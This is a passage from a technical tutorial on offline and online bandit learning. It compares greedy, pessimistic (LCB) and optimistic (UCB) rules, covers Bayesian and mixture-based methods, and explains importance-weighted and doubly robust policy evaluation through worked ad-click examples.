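and the learner picks the highest score. Setting α to zero gives the greedy rule, a negative α gives LCB and a positive α gives UCB. The size of α can be at most β = √(2 ln(K/δ)), the multiplier that makes the confidence bounds hold for all K actions together. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of rows for each action and look for the problem on which a rule has the largest regret.

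The worst-case regret of every rule in the family is at most 12√(ln(K/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the number of rows for the action with the fewest. With high probability, every average is within β/√n_min of the true value, and the adjustment moves each score by at most another β/√n_min. Every score is therefore within 2β/√n_min of the true value, and the regret from picking the highest score is at most twice that. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can have a worst case below a constant times 1/√n_min. Greedy, cautious and optimistic rules therefore all reach the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

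This is consistent with the earlier result that LCB has a useful worst-case guarantee and the greedy rule has none, because the two results cover different sets of problems. The earlier one assumed that the best action makes up at least 1/C* of the record. Xiao and colleagues let any action be the best, including the one with the fewest rows, and no rule can do well in that case. For the 21 ads, n_min is 2, so the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

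### Records on which optimism wins

Suppose we reverse the example of the 21 ads. The site has shown each of the 20 poor ads 10,000 times and the good ad only twice. The LCB rule always picks a poor ad and loses 20 percentage points. The UCB rule always picks the good ad. The greedy rule picks the good ad unless both visitors ignored it, which happens 16% of the time. UCB's success here is weak evidence for the rule, though, because it would pick the ad with two showings even if nobody ever clicked on it.

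The UCB rule has a guarantee that mirrors the one for LCB. If all the confidence bounds hold, then

q(a*) ≤ q̂(a*) + b(a*) ≤ q̂(â) + b(â) ≤ q(â) + 2b(â)

UCB's regret is at most twice the penalty on the action it chooses, whereas LCB's is at most twice the penalty on the best action. UCB therefore needs plenty of data on every bad action it might choose, while LCB needs it on just one good action.

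Xiao and colleagues argue that UCB's condition is harder to meet than LCB's. They suppose that m of the K actions, picked at random, have unlimited data and the others have one row each. LCB's bound then equals the shortfall of the best action with unlimited data, and UCB's equals the shortfall of the worst action with one row. UCB has the lower bound only if the actions with unlimited data are exactly the m worst. With ten actions, five of which have unlimited data, this is true for one of the 252 possible choices.

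That argument compares guarantees, which can be loose, so Xiao and colleagues also simulated the rules. They first tested two actions, with more rows of data for one than for the other (10 against 5, then 100 against 10), and varied the gap between the expected rewards from −1 to 1. LCB and UCB were each the best rule on half of the instances. They then added actions and gave 100 rows each to a random half or quarter of them. As the number of actions grew, the share of instances on which LCB had the lowest regret quickly approached one.

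They also built records with 100 actions, some to favour LCB and others to favour UCB. LCB won when 30% of the rows went to the best action, or to the tenth-best, and the rest were spread evenly. UCB won when the logging policy almost never played the best action, or the ten best, and played the others evenly. This could happen on a site that has just added several excellent ads, because new ads have few rows. The share of instances that LCB wins depends on how the records arise. A competent logging policy tends to give good actions more rows than they would get by chance, which helps LCB.

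### Why no rule is best on every problem

Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline rule comes close to the best possible regret on every problem. Their proof compares two problems that a learner can't fully tell apart using logged data. For learners that gather data as they go, rules that come close on every problem do exist, in the limit of long experiments.

The proof allows the actions to have different numbers of rows, but equal counts keep the arithmetic simple. Take two actions with n rewards each and Gaussian noise of variance 1. In problem 1, action 1 has an expected reward of 1 and action 2 has an expected reward of 0. Problem 2 swaps these values. The difference between the two averages has a mean of 1 or −1 and a variance of 2/n, so some records are plausible in both problems. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis testing, implies that the greedy rule, which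 chooses the action with the higher average, minimizes the larger of the two error rates. A rule that makes fewer mistakes than the greedy rule in one problem must make more in the other, so no rule does better than the greedy rule in both.

A biased rule, by comparison, picks action 1 unless action 2's average reward is more than 2/√n higher. The actions' expected rewards differ by 1, so the error rates in the table are also the regrets.

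| Rewards per action | Greedy rule, either problem | Biased rule, problem 1 | Biased rule, problem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.3% | 0.03% | 28% |
| 50 | 0.00003% | 0.000000007% | 0.017% |

In problem 1, the greedy rule's regret is about 70 times the biased rule's with eight rewards per action and about 4,000 times with 50. The ratio grows without limit as the number of rewards increases, although the biased rule's worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the best possible. So for any rule, some problem exists where a specialised rule does better by an arbitrarily large factor. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the field lacks a well-defined standard of optimality for choosing between offline rules.

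The conclusion matters less in absolute terms. With 50 rewards per action, the greedy rule errs about once in 3.5 million records, and few people would care that another rule errs even less often. The theorem shows that ratios of regret can't single out a best rule, but not that an offline learner must lose much reward.

### A criterion that favours LCB

Xiao and colleagues then propose a criterion that does favor LCB. It divides a rule's regret by a measure of the problem's difficulty, which is the expected error of a statistician who is told which action is best and must estimate its expected reward. For LCB, this ratio stays below a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the record's length on every problem. For the greedy and UCB rules, the ratio exceeds any such limit on some sequences of row counts.

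In the original ad example, the good ad has 10,000 showings, so the typical error of its average is about half a percentage point. The greedy rule's expected regret is about 19 points, or 40 times that error. In the reversed example, the good ad has two showings and a typical error of about 35 points. LCB loses 20 points, but this loss counts for little under the criterion because the best ad's value was so hard to predict.

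This criterion nearly restates the LCB guarantee, which already bounds the regret by twice the penalty on the best action. Xiao and colleagues say that it "only provides a characterization of pessimism". If missing an excellent new ad would be a serious loss for a site, its operators have little reason to accept the criterion.

### The Bayesian case for the greedy rule

A learner that trusts its prior can instead minimise its average regret over problems drawn from that prior and the records that they produce. Given a record D, picking action a in context x brings an average reward of E[q(x,a) | D], the posterior mean. The best action's reward doesn't depend on what the learner picks, so the learner minimises its average regret by picking the action with the highest posterior mean. Any penalty or bonus that changes this choice can only reduce the average reward.

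This is a greedy rule applied to posterior means, and it can behave very differently from one applied to raw averages. Suppose that expected rewards have a prior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After one reward, the posterior mean moves only 2% of the way from 0.5 to the observed value, so one lucky reward has almost no effect. After 100 rewards, it moves 69% of the way to their average. The expected rewards in the many-action simulations of Xiao and colleagues have about this spread, so a Bayesian who knew the spread would usually have preferred the well-tested actions, as LCB does. LCB's success in those simulations is therefore evidence against using raw averages, but it isn't evidence against using posterior means.

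The two approaches sometimes disagree. For example, suppose one ad has 5,000 clicks in 10,000 showings and another has 3 clicks in 4. With a uniform prior, the second ad's click rate has a posterior mean of 67%, so the Bayesian picks it. The true rate has a 19% chance of being below 50%, but on average it is 17 percentage points higher than the first ad's. The second ad's lower confidence bound is only about 1%, so the LCB rule picks the first ad.

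Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*, call this averaged regret "Bayesian suboptimality" and hold that the greedy rule suits it better than pessimism. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, they bound it by a multiple of the average posterior uncertainty about the best action. LCB's guarantee has the same form, but here the learner needs no penalty. A short argument shows why. Writing m(a) for the posterior mean,

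E[q(a*) − q(â)] = E[q(a*) − m(â)] ≤ E[q(a*) − m(a*)]

The equality holds because the chosen action's posterior mean is right on average, and the inequality holds because the learner chose the action with the highest posterior mean. Uncertainty about the chosen action, which invalidated the guarantee for raw averages, no longer does so.

The prior that Aouali and colleagues use also links the actions. In film recommendation, for example, the weights for each film might depend on shared themes such as adventure and romance, so ratings of one film help predict ratings of others. In simulations with 1,000 rows and up to 100,000 actions, the advantage over a prior without links grew with the number of actions. The method also outperformed the other methods on problems built from MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, where it had to learn the links from data. None of the methods compared penalized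 uncertainty, so the results support linked priors but don't show whether greedy or cautious choice is better.

Aouali's doctoral thesis, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), proves that the method's averaged regret falls in proportion to 1/√n, even if the logging policy never tries some actions. It also uses pessimism for a different kind of learner, which estimates a policy's value by reweighting the logged rewards.

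But the prior may be wrong, which Aouali and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. If the prior in the example of two ads were centred on 40% with the weight of 20 showings, the ad with 3 clicks in 4 would have a posterior mean of 46%, and the Bayesian would pick the other ad. The LCB guarantee needs no prior, so it holds in both cases. The case for caution therefore depends largely on whether the site has enough experience with similar ads to know which prior is closer to the truth.

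### Caution and sampling with a posterior

A Bayesian can also be cautious. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2023) studies how to choose medical treatments from past records. Its method samples many sets of reward-model weights from the posterior and discards those outside a region that holds 90% or 95% of the probability. It scores each treatment by the lowest reward that any remaining set predicts, and picks the treatment with the highest score.

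They developed their method because ordinary penalties need a multiplier, which is hard to set. In a toy problem with two treatments, they tried multipliers of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and regret depended heavily on the choice. A small multiplier gives too little protection when coverage is poor, and a large one penalises too much when coverage is good. Their method was more stable, but the user still has to choose a prior and a probability level.

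Thompson sampling draws one set of expected rewards from the posterior and picks the action that is best under that draw. The randomness helps a learner that can gather more data, because it leads the learner to try uncertain actions. Offline, it only reduces reward. In the example of two ads with a uniform prior, Thompson sampling would pick the ad with four showings 81% of the time, for an average click rate of 63.5% instead of the 66.7% from always picking that ad. Zhou and colleagues say that such randomisation contradicts pessimism.

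Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, use posterior draws differently, for problems in which actions also affect what happens next. Their algorithm repeatedly draws a model from the posterior and improves the policy by one small step within that model, so the final policy reflects many draws. It needs no explicit penalty, which is useful because penalties are hard to construct for non-linear models. However, its guarantee holds on average over the prior rather than in the worst case. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, add caution back by shifting the posterior towards models that predict low rewards, but they address uncertainty about how actions affect later situations, not noisy rewards.

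### Copying the most frequent action

As the previous section noted, copying the most frequent action has a better guarantee than LCB in a single-context bandit when the logging policy picks the best action more than half of the time. If it does so with probability p, the analysis in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* bounds the regret by

(2√(p(1−p)))^N

For p = 2/3, which means C* = 1.5, this is 0.943^N.

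Two small examples show why no single LCB penalty can achieve both this exponential rate and the best possible rate at C* = 6. In both examples, the penalty is √(L/N(a)), where a larger L means more caution, and we ignore random variation in the row counts.

With two actions and C* = 1.5, the best action has two thirds of the rows, so its penalty is √(1.5L/N) and the other action's is √(3L/N). This gives the best action an advantage of about 0.51√(L/N). The noise in the difference between the averages is also of order 1/√N, so if the expected rewards differ by about 1/√N, the probability that noise outweighs the advantage depends on L but not on N. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the regret on such a problem can be at least of order exp(−32L)/√N once L is at least 1. For the regret to fall exponentially with some power of N, as it does with copying, L must grow as a power of N.

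Suppose C* = 6, so the best action has a sixth of the rows. The penalties are √(6L/N) for the best action and √(1.2L/N) for the other, which favors the worse action by about 1.35√(L/N). If the best action is better by half that amount, the rule picks the worse one more than half of the time, and the regret is at least about 0.34√(L/N). When L grows as a power of N, the regret falls more slowly than 1/√N, the rate that a smaller penalty would achieve. For 10,000 rows, the worse action's advantage is about 3 percentage points with the usual setting of δ = 1/N and about 13.5 with L = √N.

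The learner can't look up C* in the record to choose the right rule. If one ad fills 80% of the rows, the site may have known that ad was the best or may have shown it out of habit. The learner can only tell these cases apart by using the rewards, which copying doesn't use.

### Mixing actions when data is scarce

All the rules so far, apart from those that sample from a posterior, pick a single action in each context. Zhang, Zhai and Zanette (2024) argue in *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* that a random mixture of actions can be a better choice when each action has very few rows. Their main example has 10,000 actions with one reward each. Half of the actions are good, with rewards spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The others are bad, with Gaussian rewards of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.

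A reward above 1.5 can only come from a bad action, and about seven of the 5,000 bad actions will have one. The greedy rule therefore almost certainly picks a bad action. LCB makes the same choice, because every action has one row and so the same penalty. Copying the logging policy, which here means picking an action at random, earns 0.5.

One reward gives no useful bound on the value of one action, but the average of 10,000 rewards gives a precise estimate of the value of choosing among all the actions at random. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee with 90% confidence that this random choice earns at least 0.488 on average. Choosing at random only among actions with a reward above 1 would earn about 0.96, because about 2,500 of those actions are good and only about 114 are bad.

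Their algorithm, TRUST, finds a suitable mixture without knowing how the rewards are distributed:

1. Start from a mixture that copies the record, giving less weight to actions with noisier rewards.
2. For several distances from this starting point, find the mixture within that distance that has the highest average logged reward.
3. Use simulated noise to estimate how much of each improvement luck alone could produce, and subtract this amount.
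4. Keep the mixture with the highest remaining improvement.

TRUST copies the record at distance zero and becomes the greedy rule at the largest distance. In the example with 10,000 actions, it chose a distance of about 1% of the maximum and earned 0.92. Its guarantee was about 0.6, while the guarantee for LCB was below zero.

Zhang and colleagues designed this example to make the usual rules fail. On a more ordinary problem, with 1,000 actions and expected rewards spread evenly up to 1, TRUST averaged 0.725 over eight runs and LCB averaged 0.718. TRUST's worst run was much better than LCB's, at 0.66 against 0.24. But these figures are averages over each mixture. A website that serves thousands of visitors will earn close to that average, while someone who must draw one action and keep it could still get a poor one.

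The example also doesn't show that mixtures are always necessary. A Bayesian who knew the two reward distributions, but not which actions were good, would pick the action with the highest reward not exceeding 1.5. That action would have about a 99% chance of being good. Mixing is most useful when the learner has no such prior but still wants a guarantee.

TRUST can also do worse than LCB. Its correction for luck must cover every mixture within the chosen distance, so the correction becomes large when the best policy is far from the starting point, as when one well-tested action is clearly better than the rest. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest running both methods and keeping the policy with the higher guaranteed reward.

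## How learners that can still gather data treat noise

When a learner can still gather data, trying a doubtful action brings information that can improve every later choice. Overrating an action is then less harmful than underrating it. A learner that overrates an ad shows it, sees more clicks and misses, and corrects the estimate, but one that underrates an ad stops showing it, so the estimate stays too low. Online learners therefore usually choose actions by an upper confidence bound (UCB) instead of a lower one (LCB).

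UCB's guarantee depends on the bonus of the action it chooses. This made the guarantee weak offline, but it is strong online because each choice adds a reward for the chosen action, which shrinks that action's bonus. If the bonus after n trials is c/√n, the bonuses over those trials add up to at most about 2c√n. With K actions sharing T rounds, the total regret is then at most about 4c√(KT), so the average regret per round falls towards zero as T grows.

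### Two ads and an unlucky start

Suppose a site has two new ads, A with a true click rate of 50% and B with 60%. A greedy learner shows each ad once, then always shows the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, A gets a click and B doesn't. A's average then stays above zero and B's stays at zero, so the learner never shows B again, and its expected click rate remains 10 percentage points below B's.

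The standard UCB rule, UCB1, picks the action with the highest

q̂(a) + √( 2b² · ln t / n(a) )

where t is the round, n(a) is the number of times the learner has tried action a, and rewards lie between 0 and b. For clicks, b is 1. Suppose B got no clicks in its first four showings, while A got six clicks in twelve. For the 17th visitor, A scores 1.187 and B scores 1.190, so the learner shows B again. The bonus of an ad that isn't being shown keeps growing because ln t grows, so a bad start never rules out an ad for good.

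An ad that starts very badly can wait a long time to be shown again. Once the learner knows A's click rate well, an ad shown n times without a click is shown again at around visitor e^(n/8), which is visitor 148 for n = 40 and visitor 22,000 for n = 80.

Given the same record, Thompson sampling draws a random click rate from each posterior and shows the option with the higher draw, instead of adding a bonus. With a uniform prior, the posteriors are Beta(7,7) for A and Beta(1,5) for B, so B has about a 5% chance of being shown next. If the learner keeps showing A and becomes sure that A's rate is 50%, B's chance settles at 3.1%, or one visitor in 32. When B is then shown for the fifth time, a click raises that chance to 11% and a miss lowers it to 1.6%.

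UCB1's exploration adds a limited amount of regret. If the confidence bounds hold, the learner picks an action whose average reward is Δ below the best only while twice that action's bonus is at least Δ, so at most 8b² ln t/Δ² times. Each pick loses Δ on average, so the action adds at most about 8b² ln t/Δ to the total regret. But this describes the average over many runs, and single runs can go much worse. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvari (2009) prove in *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits* that the probability of a very high regret shrinks only as a power of the number of rounds, unless the best action's reward always exceeds the second-best action's average. They warn that UCB rules may therefore not suit a risk-averse decision maker. More exploration makes very high regret less likely but raises the average regret.

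### What unequal noise changes

Estimating an action's mean reward to a given precision takes more trials when its rewards are noisier, but UCB1 gives any two actions the same exploration bonus when they have been tried equally often.

Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, analyse a rule called UCB-V, which measures the noise. It picks the action with the highest

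q̂(a) + √( 2V(a) · E / n(a) ) + 3cbE / n(a)

where V(a) is the sample variance of the action's rewards, E is usually a multiple of ln t, such as 1.2 ln t, and c is a tuning constant. This is nearly the variance-based penalty from offline learning with its sign reversed. Suppose the learner has tried two actions 1,000 times each, and their rewards have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. With c = 1, UCB-V's bonus is 0.041 for the quiet action and 0.095 for the noisy one. UCB1's is 0.123 for both.

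As in the offline version, the last term matters when the sample variance is too low by chance. After ad B's four misses, only this term can make the learner show the ad again. Audibert and colleagues show that if c is too small, regret can grow as a power of the number of rounds instead of logarithmically.

With c = 1 and E = 1.2 ln t, UCB-V's total regret is at most the sum of 10(σ²/Δ + 2b) ln T over the worse actions, where σ² is each action's noise variance. If two ads have click rates of 5% and 6%, always showing the worse one to a million visitors would lose 10,000 clicks. UCB1's bound of about 11,000 is useless here because it exceeds that loss, while UCB-V's is about 930. The improvement comes from the low variance of rare clicks, and it is largest when the worse actions have little noise, because the learner can then drop them quickly.

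UCB-V gives noisy actions a larger bonus and so more trials, which makes sense when the only way to learn about an action is to try it. But when actions share features, the learner may need fewer trials to learn about a noisy action if it tries a less noisy one instead. Kirschner and Krause (2018), in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, give a simple example in which every action comes in a low-noise and a high-noise version with the same expected reward, and the learner knows which versions belong together. A factory might, for instance, be able to measure each machine setting with a precise gauge or a crude one. The precise gauge is the better choice, but UCB and Thompson sampling don't favor it, because they rank actions by a plausible expected reward, which is the same for both versions.

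Kirschner and Krause's alternative, information-directed sampling, weighs the possible loss from an action against what one trial of it would teach. Its simpler, deterministic version picks the action with the lowest

Δ⁺(a)² / I(a), where I(a) = ln( 1 + v(a)/σ²(a) )

Here v(a) is the epistemic variance of the action's expected reward, and σ²(a) is its noise variance. Δ⁺(a) is the highest upper confidence bound of any action minus the lower confidence bound of a, so it is the most that choosing a could plausibly lose. In a Gaussian model, I(a) is twice the information that one trial gives about the unknown weights. If v is 0.01 for a machine setting, I is 0.69 with a gauge whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.01 with a gauge whose standard deviation is 1. The possible loss is the same with either gauge, so the learner uses the more precise one. It will choose an action with twice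 the possible loss if that action is more than four times as informative.

The full version chooses action probabilities that minimise the squared average loss divided by the average information. At most two actions need a positive probability.

Kirschner and Krause tested these rules on a linear problem with 30 random actions. When each action had its own noise level, a variant that counts only information about the action with the highest upper bound had lower regret than UCB, even when UCB weighted its data by noise. With equal noise, the two had almost the same regret. The randomised rule based on the formula for I above explored too much with equal noise, probably because it counts information about all the weights, including those that don't help find the best action. All these rules assume that the learner knows the noise levels, which most sites would have to estimate.

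### Why prediction error makes a poor bonus

A tempting shortcut is to give a bonus to actions whose rewards the learner predicts badly, on the theory that a bad prediction means there is more to learn. If q̂ is the learner's prediction, the average squared error is

E[(r − q̂)²] = σ² + (q − q̂)²

Only the second term shrinks with data, so an action with pure noise keeps its bonus forever. Researchers often call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of a learner that spends all its time watching random static because it can never predict the next image.

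Suppose one action always pays 0.5, and another pays 0 or 0.8 with equal probability. The second has a lower expected reward, 0.4, but its typical prediction error stays at 0.4 no matter how often the learner tries it. If the learner scores each action by adding this error to its average reward, the second action gets 0.8 and the first gets 0.5, so the learner picks the worse action in every round.

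An epistemic bonus such as σ√(2 ln t/n) also contains the noise, but divides it by √n. In this example, the bonus falls below the gap of 0.1 after about 300 trials in the first 10,000 rounds, and the learner then mostly picks the better action. In information-directed sampling, noise makes an action less attractive because a higher σ² lowers I(a), and I(a) goes to zero as the epistemic variance does. This protection against noise depends on a good estimate of the epistemic part, which is easy to get from counts but harder with a neural network.

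### Starting from a log

Many sites have a log and can also keep experimenting. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) shows that whether optimism or pessimism is the better rule for them depends on how long the learner will be in use. New information gained in the last round can't improve any later choice, but when a million rounds remain, failing to test a good action can lose a lot of reward.

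Let m be the number of logged rows, m_min the number of logged rows for the least-tried action, and T the number of online rounds. The table gives each rule's worst-case total regret against the best action, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Online rounds | UCB | LCB |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1/√m_min | 1/√m_min |
| m | √(Km) | m/√m_min |
| T, far more than m | √(KT) | T/√m_min |

LCB's regret can grow in proportion to T because the rule may never try the best action. UCB looks at least as good in every row, but LCB can have a smaller worst-case loss when we measure regret against the logging policy, which is often the policy a site already uses. Suppose ad A has 9,900 logged rows and ad B has 100. For a single choice, UCB's worst-case loss against the logging policy is of order 0.1, while LCB's is at most of order 0.011.

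Sentenac and colleagues combine the two rules in an algorithm called OTO, which explores only when it can afford to:

1. Set a benchmark γ slightly below the reward that LCB can guarantee at the start.
2. Add up how far the guaranteed rewards of all past exploratory choices, and of the action that UCB now proposes, lie above or below γ.
3. Add a fixed credit for every past round in which the learner followed LCB and for every round still to come.
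4. Follow UCB if the total is positive, and LCB otherwise.

The credit is justified because the reward from each LCB round exceeds γ by at least that amount if the confidence bounds hold. The parameter α sets the size of the credit, and α = 0 gives plain LCB. If the deployment's length is unknown, the algorithm starts with a short estimate and doubles it whenever the rounds run out.

In one simulation, ten actions with a click rate of 50% had 200 logged rows each, and ten others had none. When the untested actions all had a click rate of 25%, LCB did better than UCB over both 200 and 2,000 rounds. When one untested action had a rate of 75%, LCB still did better over 200 rounds, but UCB did better over 2,000. OTO began by exploring in all four cases and switched to LCB in the three where LCB did better. OTO's theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. At the simulation's settings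 for 2,000 rounds, it allows a loss of about 0.51 clicks per visitor relative to a logging policy that earns only 0.5, so a learner that earned no clicks would still meet it.

Sentenac and colleagues also tested the rules on data from Avazu, a mobile advertising company. Each action was a model that picks an ad by predicting clicks, and one model's past choices formed the log. When a new model was better than the old one, LCB did better over 3,000 rounds and UCB did better over 300,000. When the old model was best, LCB did better at both lengths. With α at 0.3 or 1, OTO nearly matched the better rule in each case.

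The experiment also shows that choosing a model from the log alone is risky. The model with the lowest prediction error on held-out logged clicks had an error of 0.566, against 0.666 for the old model. On a random sample of ads, its error was 0.640 and the old model's was 0.394. The log contained only ads that the old model had picked, so results on it poorly predicted how a new model would do on other ads. In deployment, the model with the lowest error on the log did worse than all three learning rules.

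### Old data from a different market

OTO assumes that the logged rewards have the same averages as future ones. In *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, Cheung and Lyu (2024) study cases where the averages may differ, such as when a company launches a product in Singapore using sales data from the United States. They prove that, without outside information about the difference, no rule can both do substantially better than UCB when the old data is accurate and match UCB whenever it is misleading.

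The proof uses two problems with identical old data, which favours action 1. Action 1 is still better in the first problem, but action 2 has become better in the second. If a learner relies on the old data enough to save many trials in the first problem, it will try action 2 too rarely in the second to notice the change. More old data doesn't help, since even an infinite amount would be the same in both problems.

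Cheung and Lyu's rule, MIN-UCB, therefore asks the user for a bound V(a) on how far an action's old average reward could be from its new one. For each action with n new rewards and m old ones, it computes two upper bounds:

new data only: r̄ + √(2L/n)

all data: (n·r̄ + m·x̄)/(n+m) + √(2L/(n+m)) + V·m/(n+m)

Here r̄ and x̄ are the new and old averages, and L is a logarithmic term that grows with time. The learner scores each action by the lower of its two bounds and picks the action with the highest score. If V is valid, both bounds hold with high probability, so it is safe to use the lower one.

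Suppose an action has 10,000 old rewards, V is 0.1, L is 10, and the old and new averages are equal. After 100 new rewards, the bonus is 0.447 with new data only and 0.144 with all data, so the old data helps. After 10,000 new rewards, the bonus is 0.045 with new data only and 0.082 with all data, so the learner ignores the old data. The learner reduces to ordinary UCB when V is infinite and pools all the data when V is 0.

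If V is too small, the learner may wrongly give up on a good action, and the impossibility result means that the learner can't reliably set V from online data. Choosing a prior for Thompson sampling involves a similar risk. Cheung and Lyu cite earlier work in which a wrong prior generally led to worse regret bounds than good online rules that used no old data.

### Biased predictions that still reduce noise

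A learner can use biased information without such a bound if it sees that information next to the true rewards. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, assume that a model can predict a reward g for every visitor, both for those who see an ad and for a large pool of others. Their algorithm, MLA-UCB, estimates the ad's expected reward as

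r̄ − λ · (ḡ_shown − ḡ_pool), with λ = N/(n+N) · Cov(r,g)/Var(g)

where n visitors saw the ad, N are in the pool, and the learner estimates the covariance and variance from the visitors who saw the ad. Suppose that the ad's click rate so far is 55%, but the model predicted 70% for these visitors and only 60% for the pool. The ad has probably had unusually keen visitors. With λ = 0.8, the estimate falls to 47%. If every prediction were 20 points too high, both averages of g would be too high by the same amount, and the estimate would not change.

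With a large pool, the variance of the estimate is about (1 − ρ²)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and rewards. A correlation of 0.7 therefore roughly halves the variance, as if the learner had twice as many rewards. MLA-UCB tries each action four times, and then picks the action with the highest

q̂_MLA + k · ( √(V_r/(n+N)) + √(Z·V_e/n) )

Here V_r is the sample variance of the rewards, V_e is the variance that remains after using the predictions, and Z is a correction close to 1. The multiplier k comes from Student's t-distribution and grows slowly with time. For Gaussian rewards and a large enough pool, Ji and colleagues prove that no rule that learns well on every such problem can achieve regret with a lower leading term.

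Ji and colleagues tested MLA-UCB on five actions whose predictions were badly wrong on average; the best action had the lowest average prediction. MLA-UCB still had lower regret than UCB whenever ρ² was above 0.1 and the pool had at least 500 predictions per action. In a second simulation, decision trees predicted rewards from visitor features. The predictions' average ρ² was 0.85 when the features fully determined the rewards, but only 0.16 after the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, because predictions can remove only the part of the noise that the features explain.

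The gains on real data were smaller. In one test, the learner chose among three commercial language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to answer exam questions. The prediction was whether a free model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered correctly, and the average ρ² was 0.146. In another test, the learner chose among 20 videos on a sharing app, and the average ρ² was 0.073. Ji and colleagues report that regret fell in proportion to ρ², which implies reductions of about 15% and 7%.

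The method works even if the model is biased, but the pool must be representative of the visitors who will see the ads. If it isn't, ḡ_pool is the wrong reference point, and the correction adds an error to the estimate that more showings won't remove.

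## Estimating a policy's value by reweighting logged rewards

Site operators with a fixed log often want to know how well a new policy would do before they show its ads to anyone. The log usually has too few rows to give a useful average reward for each pair of context and ad, but importance weighting doesn't need these averages. It estimates the policy's overall value by giving more weight to logged rewards for actions the new policy would take more often than the old one did, and less weight to those for actions it would take less often.

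### Inverse propensity scoring

The importance weight of a row is w = π(a|x)/π₀(a|x), the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's. The inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimate is the average weighted reward:

V̂_IPS(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ

Suppose the logging policy showed an ad to 10% of visitors and the new policy would show it to everyone. Logged rows with that ad then get a weight of 10, and rows with other ads get a weight of 0.

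The estimate is right on average if the logging policy gives some probability to every action that the new policy might take. In context x, the log contains action a with probability π₀(a|x), and this probability cancels the one in the weight:

E[wr] = E_x[ Σ_a π₀(a|x) · (π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) · q(x,a) ] = E_x[ Σ_a π(a|x) · q(x,a) ] = V(π)

IPS needs no reward model, but its variance can be large. The law of total variance splits the variance of one weighted reward into two terms:

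Var(wr) = E[w²σ²] + Var(wq)

For a given context and action, w is a constant and r has variance σ², so wr has variance w²σ². Averaging this over the log gives the first term. The second term is the variance of wq, the average weighted reward for a given context and action, which varies from row to row as the context and action change. This term would remain even if the rewards had no noise. Dividing the sum of the two terms by n gives the variance of the estimate.

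Suppose the example has a single context and the ad's click rate is 50%, so σ² is 0.25. The weight is 10 in a tenth of the rows, so the noise term is 0.1 × 100 × 0.25 = 2.5. The average weighted reward is 5 in those rows and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.1 × 25 − 0.5² = 2.25. The total variance is 4.75 per row, compared with 0.25 per visitor in a direct trial that showed everyone the ad.

### Adding a reward model

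A reward model q̂(x,a) can remove much of the second term. The simplest way to use one is the direct method, which averages the model's predictions for the actions that the new policy would take. The direct method has low variance, but any error in the model goes straight into the estimate. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, study an estimator that starts from the model's predictions and uses the logged rewards to correct them:

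V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ q̂(xᵢ,π) + wᵢ(rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ,aᵢ)) ]

Here q̂(x,π) is the model's prediction for the policy in context x, which is the sum of π(a|x)·q̂(x,a) over the actions. Setting q̂ to zero everywhere gives IPS. If the propensities are correct and the model comes from separate data, the variance per row is

E[w²σ²] + Var_x( q(x,π) ) + E_x[ Var_a( w(q − q̂) ) ]

The second term comes from differences between contexts, and the third from the model's errors. A perfect model removes the third term but leaves the first unchanged, because the first doesn't depend on q̂. Subtracting a perfect prediction from a reward leaves only the noise, which the estimator then multiplies by w.

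The table gives the variances for the ad the site showed 10% of the time. The last column gives the number of logged rows needed for a typical error of one percentage point.

| Method | Noise term | Other terms | Total | Rows needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 2.5 | 2.25 | 4.75 | 47,500 |
| Doubly robust, perfect model | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 25,000 |
| Direct trial | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 2,500 |

The doubly robust estimate needs ten times as many rows as a direct trial because only a tenth of the logged rows contain the ad. An ordinary average of the rewards in those rows has the same variance, 0.25/(0.1n) = 2.5/n, so the perfect model removes only the extra variance that IPS adds. The remaining variance comes from checking the model's predictions against noisy logged rewards. If the site knew its model was perfect, it could skip this correction and use the direct method, which would have no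 error in this example.

The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the model or the propensities are correct. If both are wrong, their errors multiply. Suppose the ad's true click rate is 50% but the model predicts 60%, and its true propensity is 10% but the log records 8%. On average, the direct method is then 10 percentage points too high and IPS is 12.5 points too high, but the doubly robust estimate is only 2.5 points too low.

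Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public classification data sets. They treated each class as an action and hid the outcome of every class except one chosen at random. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust one had the smaller error, and policies learned from its estimates made fewer mistakes. These data sets probably suit the doubly robust estimator, because the features of an example largely determine its class, which leaves little reward noise. With clicks, the noise term is a larger share of the total, so a good model helps less.

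### The least error that any estimator can have

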